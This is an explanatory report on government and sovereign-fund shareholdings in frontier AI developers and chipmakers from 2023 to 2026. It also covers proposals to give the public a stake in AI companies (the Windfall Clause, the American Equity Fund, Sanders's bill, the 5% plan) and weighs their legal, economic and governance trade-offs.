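Anthropic's fund has no such outside enforcer yet. If the board left the shares untouched for years, only shareholders could sue over the company's public purpose, and they would be asking the company to give away part of what they own. Anthropic has promised to publish more about the fund's governance and the valuation steps, and to report on progress towards its mission. An independent board for the fund and a minimum yearly payout would make the commitment much harder to abandon.

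## States as shareholders in AI companies, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX all have governments among their shareholders, though mostly foreign ones with small stakes. The US government has taken stakes in more than 40 companies since January 2025, but none of them is known to train frontier models. The closest thing to an American public holding is probably the stake held by UC Investments, which manages the University of California's pension money and took part in OpenAI's March 2026 funding round.

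### Gulf and Singaporean money

Abu Dhabi has the widest holdings. Its technology fund, MGX, owns shares in all three developers, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The AI group G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala launched MGX in 2024. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates.

| State investor | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI (part of SpaceX since February 2026) |
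|---|---|---|---|
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | 2024, 2025 and March 2026 | February and May 2026 | January 2026 |
| ATIC, Abu Dhabi | None known | $500 million, March 2024 | None known |
| Qatar Investment Authority | None known | September 2025, February and May 2026 | September 2025 and January 2026 |
| GIC, Singapore | None known | Over $4.5 billion since 2025 | None known |
| Temasek, Singapore | March 2026 | May 2026 | None known |
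| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | None known | None known | $3 billion, early 2026 |

Private companies usually name their investors without saying how much each one paid. OpenAI (2026) named MGX as a co-leader of its March 2026 round and Temasek as a participant, and xAI (2026) listed MGX and Qatar's fund among the backers of its $20 billion round. The best figure for a single fund is for GIC, which holds about 1% of Anthropic according to an unnamed source cited in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026).

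These stakes have done very well as investments. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, GIC's 1% was worth almost $10 billion, more than twice what GIC had paid. MGX had gained about $20 billion on Anthropic by the time it listed, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026).

HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, invested $3 billion in xAI, and its shares became SpaceX shares when the two companies merged. HUMAIN then called itself a "significant minority shareholder" in a press release carried by Zawya (*HUMAIN backs xAI with $3bln Series E investment*). The merger reportedly valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, so $3 billion would have been about a quarter of 1% of it.

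Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, Semafor reported, and later changed its mind. By then, Abu Dhabi had already bought Anthropic shares from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had invested in the company before collapsing. In March 2024, FTX sold two-thirds of its shares to about two dozen buyers. The largest buyer, ATIC, a company owned by Abu Dhabi's government, paid $500 million, according to Data Center Dynamics' *FTX sells majority of its shares in AI startup Anthropic*.

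The purchase amounted to about 2.7% of Anthropic at the sale's $18.4 billion valuation. The shares carried no votes, and Anthropic's founders kept Saudi Arabia out of the sale, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake*.

### Why the stakes bring little say

No state investor is known to have a board seat or a veto at any of the three developers. A fund holding 1% of Anthropic in ordinary shares would have about 0.7% of the votes on general matters, after allowing for the founders' special share and the non-voting shares of Amazon and Google. At OpenAI, only the Foundation appoints directors, and at SpaceX, Musk can outvote everyone else.

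The funds also had less bargaining power because they invested late. Spark Capital, an American venture firm, invested $75 million in Anthropic in 2023 and had a director on its board, according to The Business Times. GIC began investing in 2025, when many other investors wanted to buy, and got no board seat despite investing 60 times as much.

American law gives foreign states another reason to stay passive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases for threats to national security, and the president can block a deal on its advice. A 2018 law extended these reviews to small stakes in companies with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to confidential technical information, or a part in decisions about the technology. Small stakes without any of these are generally not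 reviewed. A foreign state fund that asked for a say in Anthropic's decisions could therefore expect a review lasting months, especially if the fund's chairman ran a foreign government's security policy.

The funds also gain business relationships. GIC formed a partnership with Anthropic in August 2026 to build data centres, and HUMAIN's investment accompanied an agreement with xAI for 500 megawatts of computing in Saudi Arabia. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that a delegation from the Emirates was seeking closer ties with American firms when Anthropic listed. A country that supplies a developer with land, power and computers probably has more influence over it than a country that owns 1% of its shares, because the developer would find the computers harder to replace than the investment.

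Still, MGX seems to treat its stakes at least partly as ordinary investments. In October its board discussed selling some of them to give its own investors an early return, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's third board meeting of 2026* (2026).

### How Norway votes its shares

Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests the country's oil and gas revenue, and almost all the shares it buys are listed. Until 2026 it could therefore own part of Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia but had little chance to own part of Anthropic or SpaceX. In August 2025 it was worth about $2 trillion, half as much as Nvidia (Finansavisen, *Nvidia*, 2025). It owns an average of about 1.5% of each of the world's listed companies and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any of them.

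Five days before a company's annual meeting, the fund publishes how it will vote and explains any votes against the board. In November 2025 it announced that it would oppose Musk's Tesla pay award, worth up to $1 trillion. Shareholders approved the award with more than 75% of the votes cast.

The fund also supports equal voting rights in principle, but it has little chance of getting them at Meta, where every 1% of Class A shares it owns carries only about 0.4% of the votes. Anyone can look up what Norway owns and how it voted, but MGX and GIC hold their private stakes under confidential agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether they have ever objected to a developer's actions.

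### India, France and China

Some governments want a domestic AI developer more than they want a return. India's government subsidises up to 40% of the cost of computing for selected companies through the IndiaAI Mission. It has allocated 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips to Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company founded in 2023 that builds models for Indian languages, according to Hindustan Times' *Should the government own a piece of AI companies?* Those chips would cost well over $100 million to buy.

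In return, Sarvam would issue the government convertible instruments, which turn into shares when the company next raises money. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that they would convert in a $300 million round valuing Sarvam at $1.5 billion. A 1% to 2% stake would then be worth $15 million to $30 million. If the government pays 40% of the computing bill and gets shares at the same price as other investors, the full bill would be roughly $38 million to $75 million.

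Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar told Das that the company was open to the idea (*Sarvam open to govt owning stake in frontier model firms*). By December 2026, neither side seems to have confirmed that the conversion had happened.

Indian critics object more to the strategy than to the government owning shares. Harish Mehta, a founder of the software industry association NASSCOM, told Hindustan Times that a model keeps its value only while good researchers keep improving it, and researchers can leave. A government-funded road remains even if its engineers resign. Jaspreet Bindra, an AI consultant, accepts that scarce public computing can justify a stake, but told Raj, in *What Centre's proposed stake in Sarvam means for India's AI ambitions*, that such stakes "should be the exception, not the model".

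The French state owns part of Mistral AI, the best-known European developer, through its public investment bank, Bpifrance. The bank joined Mistral's first funding round in June 2023 and was still investing in September 2025, when the company raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. Bpifrance has not said how much it owns. The lead investor in 2025 was ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, which took about 11% and a seat on an advisory committee. France has gained a domestic AI supplier, which its armed forces now use. Bpifrance and Mistral are also partners with Nvidia and MGX in a large data-centre campus planned near Paris.

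Chinese cities compete to invest in AI companies. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer that grew out of Tsinghua University, raised money in March 2025 from state-backed investors in Hangzhou (over 1 billion yuan), Zhuhai (500 million) and Chengdu (300 million). Hangzhou's investment was also meant to support local industry, by helping Zhipu serve businesses in the surrounding region. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gave its state backers a way to sell their shares. Chinese AI companies can succeed without state money, though. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a private hedge fund.

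### The United States becomes a shareholder

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, about $20.50 a share. Intel had lost $19 billion the year before and was the only major chip manufacturer making its products in the United States, according to Semafor's *Intel shares jump after reports US govt may buy stake* (2025). The government used money it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, mostly grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022. The government converted about $11 billion of support into shares, including $2.2 billion that Intel had received earlier.

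Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* reported that Intel described the US government's stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also got a warrant for another 5% at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. The warrant makes such a sale more expensive for Intel's other shareholders, which gives the government some influence over strategy without a vote. The stake peaked at $61 billion and was later worth about $41 billion, according to Mint.

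Counts of the deals since then vary slightly. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* uses a tally by the Cato Institute, a free-market research group, while Mint counts 43 deals worth around $30 billion. At least 16 of the deals Mint counted are in metals and minerals, 14 in chips and nine in quantum computing. The largest quantum deal is with IBM, which also makes AI models, but the money is for a quantum-chip factory.

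The table shows how some of the deals worked. The MP Materials percentage comes from Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US stake in Nvidia, report says*.

| Company | What the government provided | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | $8.9 billion in unpaid grants | 9.9% of the shares and a conditional warrant |
| MP Materials (rare earths) | $400 million | Preferred stock and a warrant, about 15% in total if it uses both |
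| Lithium Americas | Later repayment of a loan | Warrants for 5% |
| Trilogy Metals | $35.6 million | 10% |
| US Steel | Approval of a Japanese takeover | A veto over some decisions |

In most of these deals, the company needed a grant, a loan or a permit, and the government asked for shares in return. Frontier AI developers have raised their money privately, which probably explains why none is on the list. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government shares as a gift.

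Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal* reports that the treasury secretary ruled out a stake in August 2025. His reason was that Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, didn't need the money.

In November 2026, President Trump revived the idea of a government stake in Nvidia, saying it was "probably not too late", but he had not raised it with the company by early December. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* noted that Nvidia has no comparable CHIPS Act grants to convert into shares. At Nvidia's August 2025 value of $4 trillion, a 9.9% stake would have cost almost $400 billion, about 45 times what the government paid for its Intel stake. Trump said he was concerned about legal problems, including accusations of insider trading.

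### When the regulator owns shares

The legal basis for the deals is uncertain. The CHIPS Act lets the Commerce Department support chipmakers with grants and loans, but it does not explicitly authorise exchanging grants for shares. Mint reported that analysts consider the authority behind many of the deals untested. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the administration had built its portfolio without legislation, whereas Congress passed a law before the government bought shares in banks in 2008.

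The 1945 rule against acquiring corporations without permission from Congress may not apply to the US government's passive 9.9% stake in Intel, which doesn't act for the government. The courts might never decide this, because a plaintiff would have to show harm, and Intel's other shareholders have seen its share price rise several times over.

DeHaven objects mainly that the government, which is supposed to be a neutral referee between companies, now "has a personal stake in the teams". It holds $41 billion in Intel shares, so a rule or contract that moved Intel's price by 10% would change the value of its stake by about $4 billion. Officials could favour Intel over a rival without intending to. So far this is mostly an argument about incentives, because the government's stakes are less than two years old. DeHaven expects Democrats, who won control of Congress in November 2026, to look closely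 at them.

Trump would also have a personal conflict of interest at Nvidia, because he owns tens of millions of dollars of its shares. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

Gary Hufbauer of the Peterson Institute for International Economics raised the soft-budget problem, telling Quartz that once a state has put money into a company, it tends to put in more. Intel warned investors in 2025 that having the US government as a large shareholder could hurt its sales abroad, which made up about three-quarters of its revenue. An AI developer would face the same problem if foreign governments and companies feared that Washington controlled its models.

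Kalash thinks firm rules could contain the conflict. A company with a state shareholder should get no exemption from competition law or product liability, no preference in government contracts and no guarantee of rescue. These rules would be easier to enforce at a fund with its own managers than under the current American arrangement, where several departments make deals and no one manages the whole portfolio.

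### Influence without a shareholding

The US government had influence over Intel and Nvidia even when it owned no shares in them. Trump publicly called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign days before Intel agreed to the government's stake. In November 2026, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after a personal appeal from Trump and assurances from officials. Huang had stepped down 11 days earlier over a security scandal. Both companies depend on government decisions, especially about where they may sell their chips.

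Export control is perhaps the strongest of these tools. In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, and the Commerce Department began issuing the licences, Finansavisen reported. If profit is half of sales, that share equals 30% of the profit. A shareholder would have to own 30% of that business to earn as much, and would also share its losses. Critics argue that the arrangement is in effect a tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids.

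Government contracts give states limited financial leverage over AI companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI was earning $2 billion a month by March 2026, so even the full $200 million equalled about three days of its revenue. But a government contract also gives a developer credibility with other customers, and in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their models for $1.

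Grants of computing power matter most to smaller developers such as Sarvam. They also let a government ask for things that shares would not provide. Kalash suggests asking for guaranteed service for public bodies that depend on a model, and for a third party to hold safety documents in case the developer fails.

Golden shares are closer to ownership. They carry special powers, usually vetoes, that are far greater than their financial value. Britain used them in the 1980s to keep some control over companies it was privatising. The US government obtained one in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share pays no dividend, but it lets the president block moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, sending production abroad or closing certain plants early. OpenAI's Class N shares work in much the same way, except that a charity holds them.

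China has taken small stakes, known as golden shares, in companies that now build leading AI models. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of a key Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A 1% stake in an Alibaba subsidiary followed in 2023. Officials designed these arrangements mainly with online content in mind, but the director at ByteDance could also learn about its AI work. No Western government is known to hold a golden share in a frontier AI developer.

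## Proposals for a public stake in AI companies, 2020 to 2026

Governments that own shares in AI companies mostly bought them as investors or took them in return for aid. Since 2019, researchers, AI developers and politicians have proposed giving the whole public a claim on income from AI. Their plans differ mainly over whether companies would contribute the money voluntarily or Congress would require them to, and whether the public would also get voting rights.

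| Proposal | Who pays | What the public receives | Who votes the shares | Law needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, 2019–20 | Developers that sign, if their profits become enormous | Donations for the common good, in any country | No shares change hands | None, only a contract |
| American Equity Fund, 2021 | Large companies and landowners, 2.5% a year | Shares and cash for every adult citizen | Not specified | A new federal tax |
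| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund, April 2026 | AI companies, by donating shares | Returns from a diversified fund | Not settled | Probably an act of Congress |
| Sanders's bill, June 2026 | Companies with over $200 million of AI revenue, in new shares | Half of each company | A federal commission | An act of Congress |
| The 5% plan, July 2026 | Leading US developers, by donating shares | Yearly payments from a fund like Alaska's | Not settled | Probably an act of Congress |

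### A pledge and a yearly tax

The Windfall Clause is a promise to donate part of any enormous profits, which a developer makes before it has a serious chance of earning them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019, published at a conference in early 2020) ties the size of the donation to world output. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output. It gives away 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything beyond.

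In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes 1% of the $2.41 trillion between the two lowest thresholds, or $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The clause would raise very little today. With world output at roughly $120 trillion, Alphabet would have owed about $120 million on its 2025 profit of $132 billion, most of which came from advertising.

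Directors could probably sign such a pledge lawfully, because American courts judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the pledge to a grant of stock options, which is cheap at the time and expensive only if the company does very well. They assume a 1% chance of the $5 trillion profit and estimate the expected cost at about $650 million in today's money, though their assumptions seem to give closer to $1 billion. They also worry that a company could avoid paying through loopholes or clever accounting. No frontier developer appears to have signed.

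Altman (2021) proposed a compulsory scheme, the American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain size would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and cash to every citizen over 18. O'Keefe and two of Anthropic's founders, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, reviewed a draft of the essay.

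Altman valued American companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in ten years and that the tax would lower their value by 15%, for a total of $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion, or about $13,500 for each of 250 million adults, with roughly $8,500 of it in shares. An existing shareholder who bought no new shares would own 22% less of a company after ten years and half as much after 28.

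Altman preferred a tax in shares because companies can hide profits, delay them or move them abroad, while everyone who owns a share wants its price to rise. He also wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the tax rate, so that voters could not keep raising their own payments. At a seminar the next year, transcribed in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), he called his economic and policy predictions "probably bad".

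### OpenAI's wealth fund

OpenAI came back to the idea in April 2026 with *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which called its policy proposals "intentionally early and exploratory". One was a Public Wealth Fund. According to The Free Press Journal, the fund could invest in "diversified, long-term assets", including AI developers and companies that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens.

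Altman had already offered privately, in 2025, to give the Trump administration shares in OpenAI, according to Semafor. He imagined a cross between Alaska's oil fund and Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created that year. Anthropic had also raised the idea of national funds with stakes in AI.

### Sanders's bill

On 18 June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, proposed a 50% public stake in AI companies. His U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, quotes OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals in support. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that today's leading models exceed.

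Each company would issue new shares to the US Treasury until the Treasury held 50%. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, which would halve its existing owners' stakes. A company that paid too little would owe 60%.

Under the bill, the Treasury would get half of every share class, including the special shares that keep founders and nonprofits in control. It would hold as many of OpenAI's Class N shares as the Foundation does, and a Class T share at Anthropic alongside the trust's. The bill would override company charters, so the Foundation could not use its right to block new Class N shares. Presumably neither the Foundation nor the trust could appoint a director without the government's agreement. In an ordinary shareholder vote, 50% would usually be enough to win, because some of the other shareholders never vote.

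A seven-member commission would cast the government's votes and elect as many directors to each company's board as those votes allowed. The president would choose the commissioners from congressional leaders' lists, with no more than four from one party. The fund's directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when this reduced the company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

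Companies would also have 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else. Google, for example, would have to separate its Gemini models from its search engine. The bill bars any entity in another line of business from holding the AI company. Read literally, that would force Microsoft to sell its stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google to sell theirs in Anthropic.

Sanders's office said in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% yearly dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. But the bill would require Congress to approve the money each year and would bar any payment that required the fund to sell shares. OpenAI and Anthropic pay no dividends, and Alphabet's and Meta's are well under 1% of their share prices. If the companies paid 0.5% on average, a $7 trillion fund would collect $35 billion a year, or about $100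 a person.

His office also said that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would not have paid for its shares, so it would have no investment to lose, but its half would fall in value with the rest.

The bill was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call (2026), and FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no action after its referral to the Senate Finance Committee. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats could reintroduce it then, but to enact it they would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

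### The 5% plan and Trump's answers

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. According to Tom's Hardware, Altman's idea was for every leading American developer to put the same percentage into a fund like Alaska's. Quartz (2026) named Anthropic, Google and Meta as the other contributors and said it was unclear whether they would agree. *The State Buys In*, an investors' newsletter from Universal Asset Owners, cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake.

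A source told Axios that the talks were "very preliminary" (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Investors in the AI companies told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favour with the administration. That was easy to believe because the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models.

Trump has sounded interested in a public stake but has not committed to one. In June he said that if Americans shared in AI's success, "they're going to like it better", and that he might raise it with the big AI companies. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism for such a plan existed. On 1 October, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported his answer when TIME magazine asked about the two companies: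 "I might. Maybe I could do that." According to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*, he firmly ruled out nationalising them in the same interview. By early December 2026 the government did not appear to have taken a stake in any frontier developer, and the discussion had moved to Nvidia.

When Anthropic announced its own public benefit fund in October, Elon Musk recommended bypassing the government and giving the shares directly to the public. He also promised one SpaceX share to "every kid in America" in 2027. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) put the cost at about $10.7 billion, or $146 for each of about 73 million children. The companies made these offers at a time of public unease. In an AP-NORC poll that The National cites, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, though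 the question did not ask about ownership.

### What each person would get

The calculations below divide each stake equally among about 340 million US residents and assume the fund pays out 4% of its value a year. Many endowments pay out roughly this much, because a diversified fund can usually earn it after inflation.

| Stake | Value | Per resident | Per resident each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion (March 2026) | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
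| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion (its target in December 2026, cut from about $1.4 trillion in October) | $62.5 billion | $184 | $7 |
| 5% each of OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion | $91 billion | $267 | $11 |
| Sanders's fund, by his estimate | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $820 |

The 5% plan would pay people very little unless AI companies became far more valuable. For it to pay everyone $1,000 a year at these rates, the companies contributing 5% would have to be worth $170 trillion in total, more than the world produces in a year.

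All these figures depend on share prices holding, which is uncertain for companies that are losing money or have only just listed. They also depend on the fund being able to raise cash. OpenAI pays no dividends, so the fund would have to sell 4% of its remaining shares each year, which would reduce a 5% stake to 3.3% after ten years. The stake could still be worth more than at the start if the share price rose fast enough.

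The $7 trillion figure depends on further assumptions. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic came to about $900 billion at their valuations that June. Most of the rest would have to come from chipmakers, data-centre operators and the AI businesses of the big technology companies. The tax would also push prices down. Altman expected a 15% fall from a tax of only 2.5% a year, which would cut the yearly payment under Sanders's plan from $820 to $700.

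### Alaska and Norway

Supporters of a public stake in AI companies often point to Alaska's oil fund. Alaska amended its constitution in 1976 to save at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals in a fund whose principal it may not spend. The fund invests the money around the world. Each year the legislature can draw about 5% of the fund's average value, which it divides between public services and dividends for residents. The summary of Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the fund at more than $89 billion. The dividend was $3,284 a person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

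The Alaska Permanent Fund holds about $120,000 of assets for each Alaskan, nearly a thousand times what 5% of OpenAI would provide for each American. The 2025 dividend still used less than 1% of the fund's value, because most of the money the state draws from it pays for government.

Norway's oil and gas fund, worth $2.1 trillion according to The Fulcrum, may invest only abroad. Parliament aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year, its expected return after inflation. This money goes into the general budget and now exceeds the government's earnings from oil. Norwegians receive no personal dividend.

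Both funds turn cash from a risky industry into a broad mix of investments. A fund of AI shares would start out invested in the risky industry and stay there unless it sold. OpenAI's diversified version avoids this problem only if the fund is free to sell the shares that companies donate. One good reason to keep them is that AI shares would probably be worth most in a future where AI had taken many people's jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly describe windfall payments as insurance against becoming unemployable.

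Another difference is that Alaska and Norway owned the oil and charged companies for taking it. Sanders's bill tries to establish a similar claim by declaring AI a public resource built from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations. Supporters writing for the LPE Project, a group of left-wing legal scholars, say the models would be worthless without the public's data. That is a fair argument for some payment, but it doesn't explain why the payment should be half the company, or why a chipmaker that trained no model should owe it.

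Norway also saves a surplus, whereas the US government borrowed about $1.8 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. A government in deficit that sends out cheques from a wealth fund is borrowing more than it needs to. Such a government could sell the fund's shares and borrow less, although selling 5% of OpenAI would cover only about nine days of the 2025 US deficit.

### Whether Congress could take the shares

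The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. If a court ruled that Sanders's share transfer was a taking, the government would have to pay roughly what the shares were worth, so the public would gain nothing. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, calls the plan a seizure of property.

The bill calls the transfer a tax, and courts rarely treat a tax as a taking. Supporters can cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells from companies that packed oysters. In 2015, however, the court held that a federal programme requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop was a taking. It distinguished the earlier case because the oysters were a public resource under the state's control, while the raisins belonged to the growers. Sanders's claim that AI is a public resource would therefore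 matter in court as well as in politics.

The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would make a tax on shares unworkable. Income taxes are exempt, as are excises, which are taxes on an activity. The bill calls its tax an excise on "systemically important AI activity", but bases it on who owns the company, not on how much AI business the company does. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a tax like this one. A voluntary gift avoids both problems, though Fortune (2026) reported that the administration would probably still need permission from Congress to hold the shares.

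### What it would do to investment

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, expects Sanders's plan to slow innovation. Suppose an investor can put $10 million into a new AI company, and her stake has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $200 million and will otherwise be worth nothing. The stake is worth $20 million on average, so she invests. If the company must give the government half ownership once its revenue passes $200 million, the average falls to $10 million, the amount she put in, and she has no reason to take the risk.

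Economists often reply that a tax on existing wealth cannot discourage past investment if nobody saw it coming and nobody expects it again. Sanders's tax would recur, because it would apply to every new company that crossed the revenue line and to every later share issue. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion, already half owned by the fund, raises $30 billion. It must give the fund one new share for each share it sells, which moves about $15 billion of value from the other existing owners to the fund. Frontier developers raise money so often that these later transfers might hurt them more than the original one.

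A 5% gift would do much less damage, because it costs investors little and happens once. Altman's tax is somewhere in between. He thought the rate had to stay well below companies' average growth so that shareholders would still gain overall.

### Votes and regulation

A fund could hold shares without voting them, but Sanders wants the votes because he wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and money alone would not make that possible. The danger is that politicians would use the votes for other purposes. For example, a commission that controlled half of every major developer could press all of them on what their chatbots say about the president.

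To guard against misuse, Sanders's bill would require the commission to publish its votes every quarter, bar it from using them to coordinate competitors, and let the president dismiss its members only for neglect or misconduct. But the Supreme Court has weakened that kind of job protection since 2020, and one party could hold four of the seven seats. If the courts struck down the protection, a president could control the boards of every leading American developer. Suspending the votes would prevent this, but the public would lose its say in the companies.

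The conflict of interest that critics see in the government's Intel stake would arise with AI companies too, even if the government had no votes. Under the 5% plan, a safety rule that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would cost the government $4.3 billion, less than 0.1% of its yearly revenue, so its financial incentive to avoid such rules would be small. Under Sanders's bill, a 10% fall in value across the industry would cost the fund $700 billion, or about $2,000 for each American.

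Voters may be the bigger problem, because a stake large enough to make a real difference to their incomes is probably also large enough to affect how they vote on AI. People who receive $5 a year will not lobby against AI rules, but people who receive $820 might. Trump and Altman both present this effect as an advantage, because it would make the public want AI companies to succeed. Sanders's bill relies on the commission's duty to protect public safety to counter public pressure against AI rules.

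### Taxing the companies instead

The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits, which works much like owning non-voting shares. Taking 5% of a company's after-tax profits would be equivalent to raising its tax rate to about 25%. Congress has often changed tax rates, and doing so requires no fund, commission or new constitutional theory.

A profits tax collects nothing from companies that are losing money, whereas shares in OpenAI are already worth a great deal. But OpenAI could not easily turn those shares into cash for the public unless the fund sold them. A tax on revenue would bring in money sooner. At OpenAI's March 2026 revenue of about $2 billion a month, a 7% tax would have funded the same $5 a person as the 5% stake.

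A House bill sponsored by the Texas Democrat Greg Casar would tax major AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the units of text that models process, and raise the rate automatically if unemployment climbed (Osmonbekov, 2026). The money would create jobs in fields such as housing construction and child care. This links payments to harm more directly than share ownership does. Government ownership of AI shares would not necessarily make the companies pay for the disruption they cause (Fortune, 2026).

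Taxing AI by use also has drawbacks. Bill Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, told the 2022 seminar that Bill Gates's proposed robot tax was "a really bad idea", because a washing machine is a robot too and most tax policy tries to encourage investment. A token tax is easier to define, but it would charge a hospital using AI to read scans at the same rate as a company using it to replace its staff. Gale liked the spirit of Altman's fund but worried that people would move their money into things it did not tax, such as gold and art. He suggested a consumption tax and a basic income, which together could take more from the rich than the income tax does.

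O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall than their clause. But they argue that the clause requires persuading a few companies rather than a political majority, and that it can send money to other countries. An American tax or wealth fund would probably pay only Americans, although people around the world wrote the text that trained the models.

Ben Garfinkel, who co-wrote the clause, asked at the same seminar why anyone should hand out shares when the government could tax companies and hand out cash. Gale thought it would make little difference at first, but that people might be more likely to save shares than cash, which could build up wealth over ten or twenty years. Altman said that someone who gets $3,000 in cash resents Jeff Bezos when Amazon's share price goes up, while someone who gets a share of Amazon is pleased. Both answers depend on people holding the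 shares themselves. A government fund that sends out a yearly cheque would not give them the savings habit or much feeling of ownership, so it has little advantage over a tax unless it also uses its votes.
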